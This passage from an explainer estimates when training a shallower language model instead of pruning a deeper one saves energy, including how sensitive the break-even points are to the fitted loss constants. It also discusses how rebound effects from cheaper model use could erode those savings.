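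By the same method, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their loss equation, the 24-layer network in the running example would need about 226 billion training tokens, instead of 100 billion, to reach the 48-layer network's loss. Training it would take about 1,440 kWh, which is 165 kWh more than training the 48-layer network. Its lower energy use per token would make up the difference after about 78 billion tokens of use. Training and pruning the 48-layer network would take more energy, 1,540 kWh, and would probably produce a worse model.

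This prediction is sensitive to the constants used to estimate loss. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than constants fitted to shorter runs predict. With constants fitted to all 47 runs, the 24-layer network would need about 410 billion training tokens, and savings in use would offset the extra training only after about 630 billion tokens served, eight times the earlier prediction. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a reliable fit requires data from models trained well beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

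The method also requires a forecast of demand before training starts. Pruning has an advantage here, because a developer can wait to see how many people use the deep model before deciding whether a smaller one would save enough energy to offset its retraining.

### When cheaper use leads to more use

Every break-even point above assumes that people would use the larger and smaller models equally. If a cheaper or faster model attracts more use, some of the saving disappears. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox in the extreme case where total consumption rises. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that demand may be higher for smaller models because they respond faster.

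For a saving s on each token, total energy stays the same when use grows by:

> s ÷ (1 − s)

A 50% saving disappears if use doubles, and a 30% saving disappears if use grows by 43%. Because retraining also uses energy, slightly less growth is enough to cancel the savings. At k = 1, the 48-layer network would use 4,250 kWh to serve a trillion tokens. The pruned version would save about 1,860 kWh if it served the same number, but nothing if it served 1.88 trillion.

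Hausfather argues that the rebound is already happening. AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, yet AI's total electricity use has kept rising. Google's figures look similar. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while Brandt (*Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, 2026) reports that Google's electricity demand grew 37% in 2025.

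Neither comparison shows that efficiency caused the growth. Models became far more capable over the same period, and people would have used them more even if the energy per token had stayed the same. Google's 37% covers the whole company, including training and products unrelated to Gemini. The 33-fold fall may also overstate the general trend, because the median can drop sharply when Google moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model.

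Oviedo and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that recent improvements in models, software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, and point out that efficiency gains held down data centres' energy demand as the internet and cloud computing grew. But they are estimating what is possible, and CLEER's results give some reason to doubt that it will happen in practice. Across the closed models CLEER covers, release date had no meaningful relationship with energy use, so developers may be using efficiency gains to make models more capable.

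The evidence doesn't support a fixed rebound percentage for pruning, and the likely size depends on who runs the model. A company that prunes a model for a fixed job, such as sorting its own incoming mail, has little reason to process more text afterwards. A public service that passes the saving on through lower prices or higher usage limits will probably see more use. Where chips are scarce, the operator may immediately give the freed capacity to another model, so pruning increases output but hardly changes electricity use.
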